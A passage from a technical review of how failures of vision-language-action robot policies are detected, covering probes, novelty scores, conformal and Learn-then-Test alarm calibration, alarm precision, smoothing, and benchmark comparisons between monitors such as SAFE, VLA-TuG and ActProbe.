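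| Time | Expected to remain | Stalled run: remaining | Stalled run: score | Slow run: remaining | Slow run: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 10 s | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 15 s | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 s | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The slow run crosses the threshold at second 12, two seconds before the stalled run does. At second 15, both runs have half the task left and the same score, so the monitor can't distinguish them. With this threshold, even a perfect probe raises a false alarm on every steady run that takes longer than 24 seconds.

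The monitor can also make the reverse mistake, because being ahead doesn't raise a robot's score. If a fast robot finishes half the task in 6 seconds and then stalls, its score reaches 0.2 only at second 14. The alarm comes eight seconds after the stall, compared with four for the robot that stalled at the normal pace.

The average length μ matters as much as the probe. On the real arm, μ comes from demonstrations, so a policy that moves more slowly than its demonstrators falls behind the expected pace from the start. A task without successful recordings has no average, and the paper doesn't explain how it sets μ for unseen tasks.

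Some failures cause no delay. A robot can spill coffee beans while pouring at normal speed. On this task, the probe's step-by-step AUROC was 0.26, which is worse than guessing. With probes fitted only on other tasks, it was 0.84. The task had only 20 runs, so neither figure is reliable.

### Distance from familiar data

Training a novelty detector requires only recordings that its developers regard as normal, without failures or a schedule. FAIL-Detect (2025) fits a model of how likely a set of features is in normal operation. FIPER's image component trains a network to reproduce the outputs of another network whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network's error is lower on inputs that resemble its training data, so the error serves as a novelty score.

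Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a simpler statistic. They run the policy's fine-tuning data through the network once and store the mean μ and covariance Σ of the last-layer activations at each position in the action chunk. For a new activation f, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This distance weights each departure from the mean by how unusual it is. Suppose two entries of f vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A departure of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first entry and only 0.25 in the second. The monitor takes the largest distance over all positions in the chunk, so one strange planned action is enough to raise the alarm.

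Flow matching starts from random numbers, so the activations of policies that use it change from call to call even if the scene stays the same. Seligmann and colleagues compute the score from the same random numbers every time, so only changes in the observation can change the score.

A novelty detector's most common mistake is a false alarm over something new but harmless, such as a different tablecloth. It can also miss a failure in a familiar scene if the policy keeps changing its plan. VLA-FAIL therefore also checks the actions. It compares the unexecuted part of the previous action chunk with the new plan for the same moments, and raises an alarm if the two keep differing.

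Neither the action check nor the novelty signal was consistently better. With π0.5 on a precise block task, the area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) was 0.95 for the action check and 0.73 for novelty. On a drawer task, it was 0.62 for the action check and 0.69 for novelty.

New tasks are a harder test because almost everything about them can be unfamiliar. When Bhardwaj and colleagues applied FAIL-Detect to activations in simulation, its AUROC fell from 0.904 on seen tasks to 0.634 on unseen ones, but on their real robot arm it was 0.69 for both.

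### What the labels cost

Marking failure onsets has become cheap. Podolinsky and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model that can analyse video, label each failed episode in three passes. It first identified the kind of failure and a rough time, then narrowed the time to a single frame in a slowed-down clip, and finally described what the robot was doing in each three-second window. This cost about one cent per failed episode, and less than $50 for all the project's annotations.

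The failures themselves are harder to obtain. On the real arm, the researchers ran 399 attempts at eight tasks to collect 254 failures, and every attempt takes up a robot's time. Seligmann and colleagues add that collecting failures can be unsafe. The main practical argument for progress and novelty probes is that they can instead reuse the recordings that trained the policy.

Identifying the onset also takes some judgement. The instructions to Gemini define it as the earliest moment when the mistake responsible for the failure becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake, the onset is when a human operator would take over. If the robot is merely too slow, it is the end of the episode.

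Park and colleagues checked GPT-5.2's onsets by showing 76 failed episodes to four machine-learning researchers, who agreed with the model in 90.7% of their ratings. The raters saw the model's answer first and could accept small timing errors, so they would probably have agreed with it less often if they had marked the onsets independently.

Small errors in marking when a failure begins can change how methods rank. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every onset one second later, the ranking on LIBERO-X stayed the same. But on the real arm, where most failures begin about four to eight seconds into an attempt, the same shift moved *SAFE*'s LSTM ahead of VLA-TuG.

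### Learning the clock or the camera instead

Even with correct labels, a probe can learn a shortcut such as elapsed time, so *SAFE* cuts episodes to equal length before scoring them. The risk is greater for an LSTM, which can count calls, than for a linear probe that reads one activation at a time, which has to infer the time from the scene if the policy receives only the current observation. In simulation, *Hide-and-Seek* limits its LSTM's history to at most 16 short windows, which makes counting harder. Pre-onset labels also help because they remove the long final stretch that only failed episodes have.

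A progress probe that took the same shortcut, tracking only elapsed time, would fit its training data well because elapsed time and remaining work change together in every successful recording. If the robot then stalled, the probe's estimate of remaining work would keep falling on schedule and the score would stay near zero, so the monitor would never raise an alarm.

A detector could also learn to recognise damaged or blocked images instead of signs of failure. The policies rarely failed on the original LIBERO-10 tasks, so Podolinsky and colleagues mixed 250 normal episodes with 250 in which objects partly blocked the main camera's view. With π0.5, 110 of the 500 episodes failed. In the extreme case where all 110 failures came from the blocked half, a detector that recognised only the blocked view would catch every failure but raise false alarms on 140 of the 390 successes, or 36%. It could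 do so from the first image, so every detection would count as early.

On the paper's scale, this detector would score about 55 out of 100, more than VLA-TuG's 47.9 on unseen tasks. The real division of failures may be less extreme. The comparison doesn't show that VLA-TuG relies on the blocked view, but its score on this benchmark can't rule that out. A shortcut of this kind could also help explain why the choice of label mattered so little on LIBERO-10.

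A probe can learn which task the robot is doing. Suppose one task fails 80% of the time and another 20%, with equal numbers of attempts. A probe that only identifies the task has an AUROC of 0.80 over the two tasks combined, but only 0.5 within each. Testing on unseen tasks reduces this problem, because the probe cannot have learned their failure rates.

Developers can check for all of these by training comparison probes that receive only the elapsed time, the task name or the state of the camera view. They can also compare failures with successes on the same task, at the same elapsed time and with an equally clear view. If the main probe still tells them apart, it must be detecting something about the attempt itself.

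## Setting the threshold for an alarm

A probe's score has no fixed unit, so developers have to set the alarm threshold from recorded episodes. The usual method is conformal calibration, which uses the scores of held-out successful episodes to find a threshold that new successes will rarely cross.

### One threshold for the whole episode

In the simplest version, which Podolinsky and colleagues call max-conformal, developers take n successful episodes that played no part in training the probe and note the highest score in each. They sort these n numbers and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

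k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the acceptable false-alarm rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 successes and α = 10%, k is 18. A new success brings the number of episodes to 20. If nothing sets the new episode apart from the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. That score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which happens with probability 2/20, or 10%.

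Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the episodes were equally likely to have come in any order. The argument requires no other assumption, so it holds even if the probe is poor.

The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few successes. With 10 successes and α = 10%, the threshold is the highest of the 10 scores, and a new success has a 1/11 (9%) chance of exceeding it. Without the correction, the threshold would be the ninth score, and the chance would be 2/11 (18%). *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), whose detector represents the scene as a graph of objects, omits the correction and so treats its error level as approximate.

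Calibrating on whole episodes instead of single steps is also important. If 5% of the steps in successful episodes crossed the threshold and the steps were independent, a successful 60-step episode would have only about a 5% chance of avoiding a false alarm (0.95⁶⁰). In practice, the steps are correlated because each image depends on the robot's previous movement, so the rate per step doesn't determine the rate per episode. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) avoids this problem by calibrating STAC, which checks whether successive plans agree, on scores from full trajectories.

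### The time-varying band in *SAFE*

*SAFE* uses functional conformal calibration, in which the threshold changes during the episode. This suits its MLP, whose running total rises even when all is well. A fixed threshold high enough for the end of an episode would be too high to catch anything near the start. The threshold at time t is

δₜ = μₜ + hₜ

where μₜ is the average score of the successful calibration episodes at that time and hₜ is a margin. To find the margin, the software first estimates how widely successes normally spread around the average at each time, Sₜ. It then finds the largest deviation above the average in each successful episode i, measured in units of that spread:

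Dᵢ = maxₜ (sᵢₜ − μₜ) / Sₜ

Finally, it sets hₜ = q·Sₜ, where q is a high quantile of these deviations. The simpler method similarly takes a high quantile of the highest scores.

Suppose the average scores at three moments are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the spreads are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1, and q is 2. The thresholds are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. A score of 0.35 raises an alarm at the first moment but not at the other two.

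If new successes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes, a new success stays below the band for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − α, so the false-alarm rate is at most α. The calculation uses no failed episodes, so it doesn't bound the rate of missed failures. Even a probe that output random numbers would have the same guarantee. With α = 10%, it would flag about 10% of both successes and failures.

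Even on familiar tasks, the guarantee in *SAFE* is not quite exact, because *SAFE* calibrated the band on the same held-out episodes it had used to choose settings such as the learning rate. The probe may therefore separate those episodes slightly better than new ones.

A time-varying threshold also relies on the robot keeping its usual pace. Suppose scores normally peak during the grasp at second 5 and then fall, and the threshold follows them. If poor lighting slows the robot and it grasps at second 8, the harmless peak arrives after the threshold has dropped and sets off a false alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold for this reason.

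### Bounding missed failures as well

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate VLA-TuG with Learn-then-Test (LTT), a method that can bound several error rates at once. It requires both successful episodes and failed ones in which the onset of failure is marked. The developers choose two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early detection rate, along with a permitted chance of error (10% in the paper).

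LTT then statistically tests thresholds from a list of 181 candidates. It accepts a threshold only if the calibration results would be very unlikely for a threshold that violated at least one target. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. To limit this risk, LTT starts from 40 points on the list and works upwards from each until a threshold fails. It allows each of the 40 sequences a 0.25% chance of error, so the overall chance of accepting a bad threshold is at most 10%.

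This example uses 80 successes and 100 failures, about the size of the calibration sets for LIBERO-X. The targets are at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection. A threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would produce 16 false alarms on average. The probability that it produces six or fewer is 0.18%, and the probability that it produces seven or fewer is 0.53%, so a threshold passes only if it produces at most six. To pass, it must also trigger an alarm at or before the onset in about half of the failures. For the same 20% target, max-conformal calibration would choose a threshold that 15 of the 80 successes exceed.

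The researchers use the accepted threshold with the highest early detection rate on the calibration episodes. If no threshold passes, LTT returns none, so developers learn before deployment that the probe is too weak, or the calibration set too small, for what they want.

The LIBERO-X tests comprised 14 runs, each with a different data split or random seed. With false-alarm targets from 15% to 50%, LTT returned no threshold in 4 to 7 runs. This range partly reflects how the researchers chose the early detection target. For each of these false-alarm targets, they reported the highest early detection target that LTT could certify in at least half of the runs, so at most seven runs could lack a threshold. With a false-alarm target of 10%, which allowed only one false alarm in 80 successes, LTT returned no threshold in any run.

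LTT needs many successes for calibration. Each run on the real arm had only 12 to 14, and the researchers did not apply LTT to them. Even with no false alarms in 14 successes, a test at the 0.25% level could not certify a false-alarm rate below about 35%. Certifying a rate of 10% would require at least 57 successes without a false alarm, and certifying 1% would require at least 597.

### How often the bounds held

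On held-out episodes of familiar tasks, LTT met both targets in every run where it returned a threshold. On unseen tasks, it met them in most runs, except at the loosest false-alarm target. The table compares the three methods on the same 14 runs, but the LTT percentages cover only the runs where LTT returned a threshold.

| False-alarm target | LTT: early detection target | LTT: runs with a threshold | LTT: false-alarm target held, unseen | LTT: early detection target held, unseen | Max-conformal: target held, seen / unseen | Functional: target held, seen / unseen |
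|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 0 | – | – | 57% / 50% | 71% / 36% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 | 86% | 71% | 57% / 14% | 64% / 29% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 | 71% | 57% | 57% / 21% | 79% / 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 | 75% | 75% | 57% / 7% | 79% / 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 | 86% | 57% | 57% / 0% | 71% / 7% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 | 60% | 80% | 64% / 0% | 64% / 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 | 40% | 90% | 71% / 0% | 50% / 0% |

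The paper's abstract gives a figure of "at most 21%" for the rival methods on unseen tasks, but its table shows 29% for functional calibration at the 15% target. Both methods' figures are even higher at the 10% target, for which LTT gave no result.

The 57% on familiar tasks is roughly what the theory allows, because a conformal guarantee concerns the average over many possible calibration sets. One set may happen to contain unusually calm successes and give a threshold that is too low, while another gives one that is too high. On average, max-conformal calibration produced 9.3% false alarms for a target of 10%, and 19.2% for a target of 20%. LTT gives a stronger guarantee that the threshold it returns meets both targets with 90% confidence, which is more useful to someone with one robot and one calibration set.

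Neither guarantee covers unseen tasks, where LTT seems to do better mainly because it leaves a wide margin. Max-conformal calibration with a 10% target gave 15.6% false alarms and 35.3% early detection there, while LTT with a 20% target gave 15.5% and 37.0%. The LTT averages come from only seven runs, so the two aren't exactly comparable. But the results suggest developers could get much of the same protection by calibrating conformally for half the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. They would still lack a bound on missed failures and a warning if their targets were out of reach.

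The percentages are also imprecise. With seven runs, one run changes the result by 14 points, and the 14 runs contain only ten different sets of unseen tasks.

*SAFE* reports a similar problem. On unseen tasks, its false-alarm rate exceeded α on three of the five benchmarks, including the one on the real arm. It stayed close to α on the other two, which tested OpenVLA in LIBERO and a version of π0 in SimplerEnv, another simulator.

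### How likely an alarm is to be right

A false-alarm rate of 15% does not mean that 85% of alarms are right. The share of correct alarms also depends on how often the robot fails. Let r be the failure rate, d the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N episodes, r·N fail and d·r·N of those raise an alarm. The other (1 − r)·N succeed, and f·(1 − r)·N of those raise one too. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' rule:

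P(failure | alarm) = r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

For a monitor that detects 60% of failures and raises false alarms in 15% of successes, 10,000 attempts give these results:

| Failure rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 3,480 | 630 | 85% |
| 10% | 600 | 1,350 | 31% |
| 1% | 60 | 1,485 | 4% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows. But as the policy improves, failures become rarer, so an operator has less reason to believe an alarm.

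The value 1 − α is the probability that a successful episode raises no alarm. *SAFE* states that when a score leaves the band, "we can declare a failure with nominal confidence" of 1 − α, which is easy to misread as an 85% chance of failure when α = 15%. The table shows how far the chance of failure after an alarm can be from 1 − α.

Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn their two LTT targets into a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct. Conformal calibration can't provide this bound because it sets no minimum for d. The bound ranges from 58% to 71%, depending on the targets. It held in every certified run on familiar tasks and in 70% to 100% of certified runs on unseen tasks.

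These figures depend heavily on the calibration sets, in which about 58% of episodes were failures. When the targets for false alarms and early detection are both 15%, d and f cancel out and the bound equals the failure rate, which flagging episodes at random would also achieve. The 71% comes from targets of 20% for false alarms and 35% for early detection. If the robot failed in 10% of its attempts, the same pairs of targets would guarantee only 10% to 16%.

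The researchers acknowledge that the failure rate can drift and suggest tracking it with a moving average during deployment. This would correct the estimate, but it wouldn't make the alarms more reliable. At a failure rate of 1%, a monitor that detects 60% of failures would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% for half of its alarms to be correct. To certify that rate at the level LTT uses, developers would need nearly 1,000 successes with no false alarms. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how disruptive each needless intervention is.

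### An AUROC of 0.972 and three warnings per episode

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* shows that a monitor can score well and still be one that few operators would leave switched on. Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO-10 tasks, 20 times each, first with normal images and then with a black rectangle over part of the view. The rectangle cut the number of successes from 57 to 17 out of 100. A linear probe on layer 16 then reached an AUROC of 0.972, while a baseline that measured how much the planned actions varied under small image changes reached 0.496.

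The researchers calculated the 0.972 from failed episodes only, by testing whether the probe gave higher scores to the last 15 or so steps before the failure than to other steps. It does not measure how well the probe separates failed episodes from successful ones. Those last steps are rare, so even a probe that ranks steps well can produce mostly false positives. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are among those last steps, was only 0.352.

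The test also reused the tasks, starting positions and random seed of the training episodes, so every test episode began exactly as a training episode had. The probe could have learned to recognise those scenes. Mahato and Ren describe the result as "retrospective separability" rather than prediction. They chose layer 16 without a rule fixed in advance, and layer 10 reached only 0.801. A version of the experiment with shifted colours produced no failures in 100 episodes. This is hard to reconcile with the 43 failures on unaltered images, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

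The researchers set the warning threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores from clean episodes, meaning those with unaltered images. A warning starts when two scores in a row cross the threshold, lasts for three steps, and can't recur for another five. The layer-16 probe gave 3.32 warnings per clean episode, while the other probes gave between 3.97 and 6.05.

Most of these warnings result from the choice of threshold. The layer-16 warnings were active for 2.63% of steps, which implies episodes of about 380 steps. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, 5% of those steps, or about 19 per episode, score above the threshold however good the probe is. The two-crossing rule and the pause merge these crossings into a few warnings. A threshold based on the highest score of each successful episode would have prevented most of the warnings, but it would also have caught fewer failures.

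The 3.32 may overstate false alarms, because "clean" describes only the image. The policy often failed on clean images, so some of the warnings may have been right. The figure could also be too low, because the researchers counted warnings in the same episodes they used to set the threshold, and new episodes could produce more.

Mahato and Ren also tried three automatic responses to a warning: taking a dummy action that does nothing, repeating the previous action, and ending the episode. Their appendix gives AUROC, lead times and warning counts for each but no task success rates, so it doesn't show whether any response helped. When the robot responded to layer-16 warnings with the dummy action, the monitor had a long lead time of 182 steps, but it also gave about ten warnings per episode. A monitor that warns so often will nearly always have warned long before a failure.

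### Smoothing the score over time

A single high score may be noise, so many monitors require more evidence before raising an alarm. The simplest method is the two-crossing rule, which requires two steps in a row to cross the threshold. If each step had an independent 5% chance of crossing, two given steps in a row would both cross 0.25% of the time. Neighbouring steps usually resemble each other, so the actual reduction in false alarms is smaller.

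Another option is to combine several steps before applying the probe. Park and colleagues tested different numbers of steps and got the best accuracy with four for OpenVLA and eight for π0. For π0, eight was also the number of steps between policy calls.

A third approach, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up weak evidence and gradually discards it. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, describes a version for monitoring a robot's actions, but it would work the same way on a probe's scores. The software first converts each score into a p-value pₜ, the share of normal scores that are at least as extreme. It then updates a total:

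Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 1[pₜ < α] − α)

The term 1[pₜ < α] is 1 if the score is unusual and 0 otherwise. With α = 5%, an unusual step adds 0.95 and an ordinary one subtracts 0.05. If the alarm limit is 2, three unusual steps in a row bring the total to 2.85 and raise an alarm. After a single unusual step, the total takes 19 ordinary steps to return to zero.

In a long enough episode, this version's total will reach any limit by chance, even when the robot is operating normally. By definition, 5% of normal steps are unusual, so the average gain per step (0.05 × 0.95) equals the average loss (0.95 × 0.05), and the total has no tendency to fall. Developers would have to raise the limit for longer tasks or subtract more than α at each step. Gupta tested action statistics, such as how often the motion reverses, only in simulation and gives no results for CUSUM alarms.

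All smoothing delays the alarm. If the policy runs every half-second, waiting for a second crossing adds half a second, which may be longer than a slipping cup takes to fall. Smoothing also changes how often successful episodes raise an alarm, so developers should calibrate the threshold with smoothing included. They can smooth the scores from each held-out success, then set the threshold from the highest smoothed scores.

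### When new episodes differ from the calibration set

A new task can break exchangeability even if the robot performs it well. For example, the running total of *SAFE*'s MLP has twice as many steps to grow on a task that takes twice as long, so a good attempt can push it outside a band fitted on shorter tasks.

Familiar tasks can change too, through clutter, different lighting or a reworded instruction. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) reran the policy with such changes and added the resulting episodes to *SAFE*'s calibration set. On a real arm, the area under the curve of detections against false alarms rose from 0.26 to 0.34 with π0 and from 0.55 to 0.66 with π0-FAST. The probe was unchanged, so the whole gain came from better thresholds. The curve comes from only nine values of α, so these areas are not comparable with ordinary AUROC values.

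Adding altered episodes to the calibration set doesn't restore the guarantee. Rajaprakash and colleagues do not assume that the altered and original episodes are exchangeable. The method helps only to the extent that the alterations resemble what the robot later encounters, and developers can include only the changes they think of, such as clutter.

The monitor can also break exchangeability by intervening. Calibrating on whole episodes accounts for the effect of each movement on the next image, provided the policy runs undisturbed. Until the first alarm, a monitored episode runs as a calibration episode would, so the bound still applies to that alarm. Once the monitor has paused or corrected the robot, the rest of the episode differs from the calibration episodes. In Mahato and Ren's experiments, the layer-16 probe's AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.815 when warnings triggered the dummy action,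 and to 0.740 when they made the robot repeat its last action.

Interventions also distort the data for the next calibration. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody learns whether that attempt would have succeeded, so the recorded successes include only attempts that stayed below the threshold. Suppose the first threshold stops 10% of the attempts that would have succeeded. If developers recalibrate on the remaining 90% with the same α, the new threshold will stop 10% of those too, and the false-alarm rate will rise to 19%. A third threshold set the same way will raise it to 27%. Developers can avoid this by letting the monitor record its alarms without acting on them in a random sample of attempts, on tasks where a failure would do no harm.

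## How accurately probes detect failing tasks

Comparisons between monitors usually begin with AUROC, because choosing a good threshold can't fix a score that ranks failures below successes. *SAFE* measured AUROC in simulation for OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, and for a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv. On LIBERO-10, the researchers trained the probe on seven tasks, held out three, and averaged the results over three different splits of the tasks.

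On the unseen tasks, the MLP scored 0.73 with both OpenVLA and π0, 0.80 with π0-FAST and 0.85 in SimplerEnv. Its average was 0.78, compared with 0.81 on familiar tasks.

Most of this accuracy doesn't require a trained readout. A simpler method, which measures the angle between each new activation and stored ones from successes and failures, scored 0.74 on unseen tasks. The policy's confidence in its own action tokens was much worse at detecting failures, scoring between 0.54 and 0.62.

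Monitors that read only actions sometimes did better than the probes. STAC, which checks whether successive plans agree, scored 0.85 on unseen tasks with π0-FAST, just ahead of *SAFE*'s LSTM at 0.84. With π0, measuring how much the gripper commands varied across ten sampled plans scored highest, at 0.75. Both methods need extra plans from the policy, which takes extra computing time.

### How many failures a probe catches, and when

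AUROC doesn't show how many failures a monitor catches at a tolerable false-alarm rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this for their progress probe on six tasks from VLABench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They recorded 50 successes and 50 failures per task, 600 episodes in all. With false alarms held at 5%, these were the shares of failures detected at different points in the episode:

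| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| *SAFE*, MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| *SAFE*, LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, as released | 1% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

The progress probe caught 64% of failures (about 192 of 300) by the end of the episode, but none in the first quarter. Some failures may not have begun by then, and a stalled robot takes time to fall behind schedule. *SAFE*'s LSTM was the only monitor that caught more than 1% of failures in the first quarter, but it was trained on 300 failed episodes, while the progress probe was trained on none.

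The progress probe's AUROC over whole episodes was 0.909, slightly below *SAFE*'s MLP at 0.930 and LSTM at 0.923. Part of that 0.909 may reflect elapsed time alone. Because the score measures how far a run lags behind an average schedule, it keeps rising once the run has lasted longer than the average success. At twice the average length, it is at least 1 even if the probe estimates that no work remains. A plain timer would also catch failures that run to the time limit, but the researchers did not include one as a baseline.

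### Detection before the failure onset

Podolinsky and colleagues compare monitors with the same early-detection score they used for labelling schemes, which treats an alarm after the failure onset as a miss. It is the average early detection rate, E, over all false-alarm rates f from 0 to 40%:

A = (100 / 0.4) × ∫ E(f) df, with f running from 0 to 0.4

A perfect monitor scores 100. A monitor that flags randomly chosen episodes at the first step has an early detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, so it scores 100 × (0.4² / 2) / 0.4 = 20.

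A monitor can score below 20 and still separate failures from successes. A monitor that detects every failure one second after onset and raises no false alarms scores 0. The measure suits monitors meant to prevent mistakes, but it understates the value of those that only have to stop the robot after a mistake.

The main monitors scored as follows on tasks that were not in the probe's training data. "New combinations" are tasks whose elements, such as the skill and the type of object, were familiar separately but not together. The Mahalanobis monitor has no trained network and measures whether an activation is closer to those from past failures or past successes.

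| Monitor | LIBERO-10, π0.5 | LIBERO-10, GR00T | LIBERO-X, new tasks | LIBERO-X, new combinations | LIBERO-X, new skills | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 47.9 | 47.4 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| *SAFE*, LSTM | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| *SAFE*, MLP | 39.9 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 | 20.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 40.2 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| STAC | 36.4 | 17.5 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 21.5 | – |

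VLA-TuG's clearest lead was on new skills, where it scored 39.0 against 30.1 for *SAFE*'s LSTM. Both scores are averages over eight held-out skills, with standard deviations of 7.0 and 8.5 respectively. On new tasks and new combinations, at least one version of *SAFE* did about as well as VLA-TuG or better. On LIBERO-10 with π0.5, VLA-TuG led every other monitor in the table, but by at most 13 points, and its standard deviation was 20.9.

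On the real arm, the scores of 25.8 and 25.1 are effectively equal because they are averages over 40 data splits with standard deviations of 11.6 and 18.8. Averaged over the thresholds, VLA-TuG caught about 26% of failures in time and raised false alarms in about 20% of successes. It scored 47.6 on held-out episodes of familiar real tasks, so most of its advantage over random flagging disappeared on new tasks.

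Results on familiar tasks are a poor guide to results on new ones. In LIBERO-X, the Mahalanobis monitor scored highest on familiar skills, at 71.2, but dropped to 15.9 on new skills. VLA-TuG dropped from 67.8 to 39.0.

### Monitoring actions instead of activations

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActProbe* that a monitor doesn't need activations. Their monitor computes two numbers from each action chunk. The first is the mean squared difference between the previous plan and the new one for the moments that both cover. If the previous plan for two moments was 0.2 and 0.4 and the new one is 0.3 and 0.1, the squared differences are 0.01 and 0.09, and their mean is 0.05. A high value means that the policy keeps revising its plan. The second number is the overall size of the commands in the chunk. Oversized corrections often precede a failure.

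A small LSTM reads these two numbers and the elapsed share of the time limit. It also receives an encoding of the instruction at the start of the episode. The researchers tested it with four policies on LIBERO-10 and RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, and computed AUROC from only the first quarter of each episode. ActProbe averaged 0.74 over the four settings with unseen tasks, while *SAFE*'s MLP averaged 0.65. The two were much closer on familiar tasks.

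Activations mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, and Huang and colleagues think this leads probes to overfit the training tasks. An action monitor also works on closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot read, and can be moved between policies. ActProbe, an action monitor trained on GR00T, scored between 0.58 and 0.70 across six categories of task when applied to π0.5 without refitting. An activation probe would normally need refitting because activations differ between policies.

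But most of ActProbe's advantage over *SAFE*'s MLP depends on the instruction. In a test with GR00T on five categories of RoboCasa task, ActProbe's scores average 0.77 with the correct instruction, 0.67 with no instruction and 0.57 with an instruction from a different category. *SAFE*'s MLP averages 0.66 on the same categories.

The first-quarter measure may also favour monitors that can track time. Failed episodes usually run to the time limit, so if the measure uses a quarter of each episode's own length, it includes more steps from failures. Their highest score then tends to be higher because it is taken over more steps. ActProbe receives the elapsed time directly, and the running total of *SAFE*'s MLP grows with every step, so both could benefit.

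Podolinsky and colleagues trained ActProbe with its published code and found the reverse ranking. On unseen simulated tasks, ActProbe scored below *SAFE*'s LSTM on their early-detection measure in all five settings. The results may conflict partly because the kinds of failure differed. In 37% of the LIBERO-X failures, the robot went for the wrong object, which it can do with a steady plan and ordinary movements. Such failures were almost absent from LIBERO-10, where ActProbe scored 26.7 and 30.1. On LIBERO-X it scored 22.7 on new tasks, 13.9 on new combinations and 13.6 on new skills. This explanation is tentative because STAC doesn't show the same pattern.

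Each team tested its own monitor against a rival's, so both rankings should be treated with caution. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide a partial check, since their comparison included neither ActProbe nor VLA-TuG. On their unseen simulated tasks, FIPER's action component, which measures the uncertainty of the planned motion, scored 0.843 and its image component scored 0.661. *SAFE*'s MLP scored 0.896 and the progress probe 0.900. Action signals can therefore work well on new tasks, but the activation probes were more accurate here.

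### Why *SAFE*'s scores vary

*SAFE* serves as a baseline in all of these comparisons, and its scores on unseen tasks differ widely:

| Study | Setting | Measure | MLP | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Simulation, three policies and a reproduction of π0 | AUROC, episodes trimmed to equal length | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Simulation, π0.5 | AUROC, whole episodes | 0.90 | 0.86 |
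| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Real arm, π0.5 | AUROC, single steps | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulation, four policies | AUROC, first quarter of episode | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Simulation, π0.5 and GR00T | Early detection, random flagging = 20 | 23.5–46.2 | 30.1–51.2 |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Real arm, GR00T | Early detection, random flagging = 20 | 20.2 | 25.1 |

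The choice of measure explains some of the variation. *SAFE* and *ActProbe* both include results for OpenVLA and π0 on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks. The first-quarter scores in *ActProbe* are 6 to 17 points lower there than the scores in *SAFE*, which is unsurprising because many failures have barely begun by then.

Scores vary with the tasks even when the measure and the policy stay the same. In tests by Podolinsky and colleagues on LIBERO-X, the MLP scored 42.3 on new tasks and 23.5 on new skills. Scores also vary with the policy. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, the LSTM scored 34.9 with π0.5 and 51.2 with GR00T.

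The replications also changed the input. *SAFE* reads the last layer before the actions, but Podolinsky and colleagues gave its readouts the same backbone activations as their own probe. Bhardwaj and colleagues used one set of activations for every monitor of this type. These are fair tests of *SAFE*'s readouts and training labels but not of the complete method, so a low score could mean that the readout is poor or that it needs a different layer.

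For these reasons, a developer cannot look up a single accuracy figure for *SAFE* before using it. Comparisons within one study, on the same episodes, are more informative than comparisons between studies.

### Differences between policies

The best monitor can depend on how a policy fails. Gupta compared three policies in simulation using only their actions. The paper calls them VLAs, but they are much smaller than most VLAs and aren't built on a pretrained vision-language model. VQ-BeT selects motions from a learned list of discrete options. Diffusion Policy starts from random numbers and refines them into a smooth motion. ACT outputs a continuous action chunk. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a block across a flat surface, while ACT controlled two arms with 14 joints in total.

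The AUROC for predicting failure was:

| Signal | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the motion reverses | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Violations of a speed limit | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

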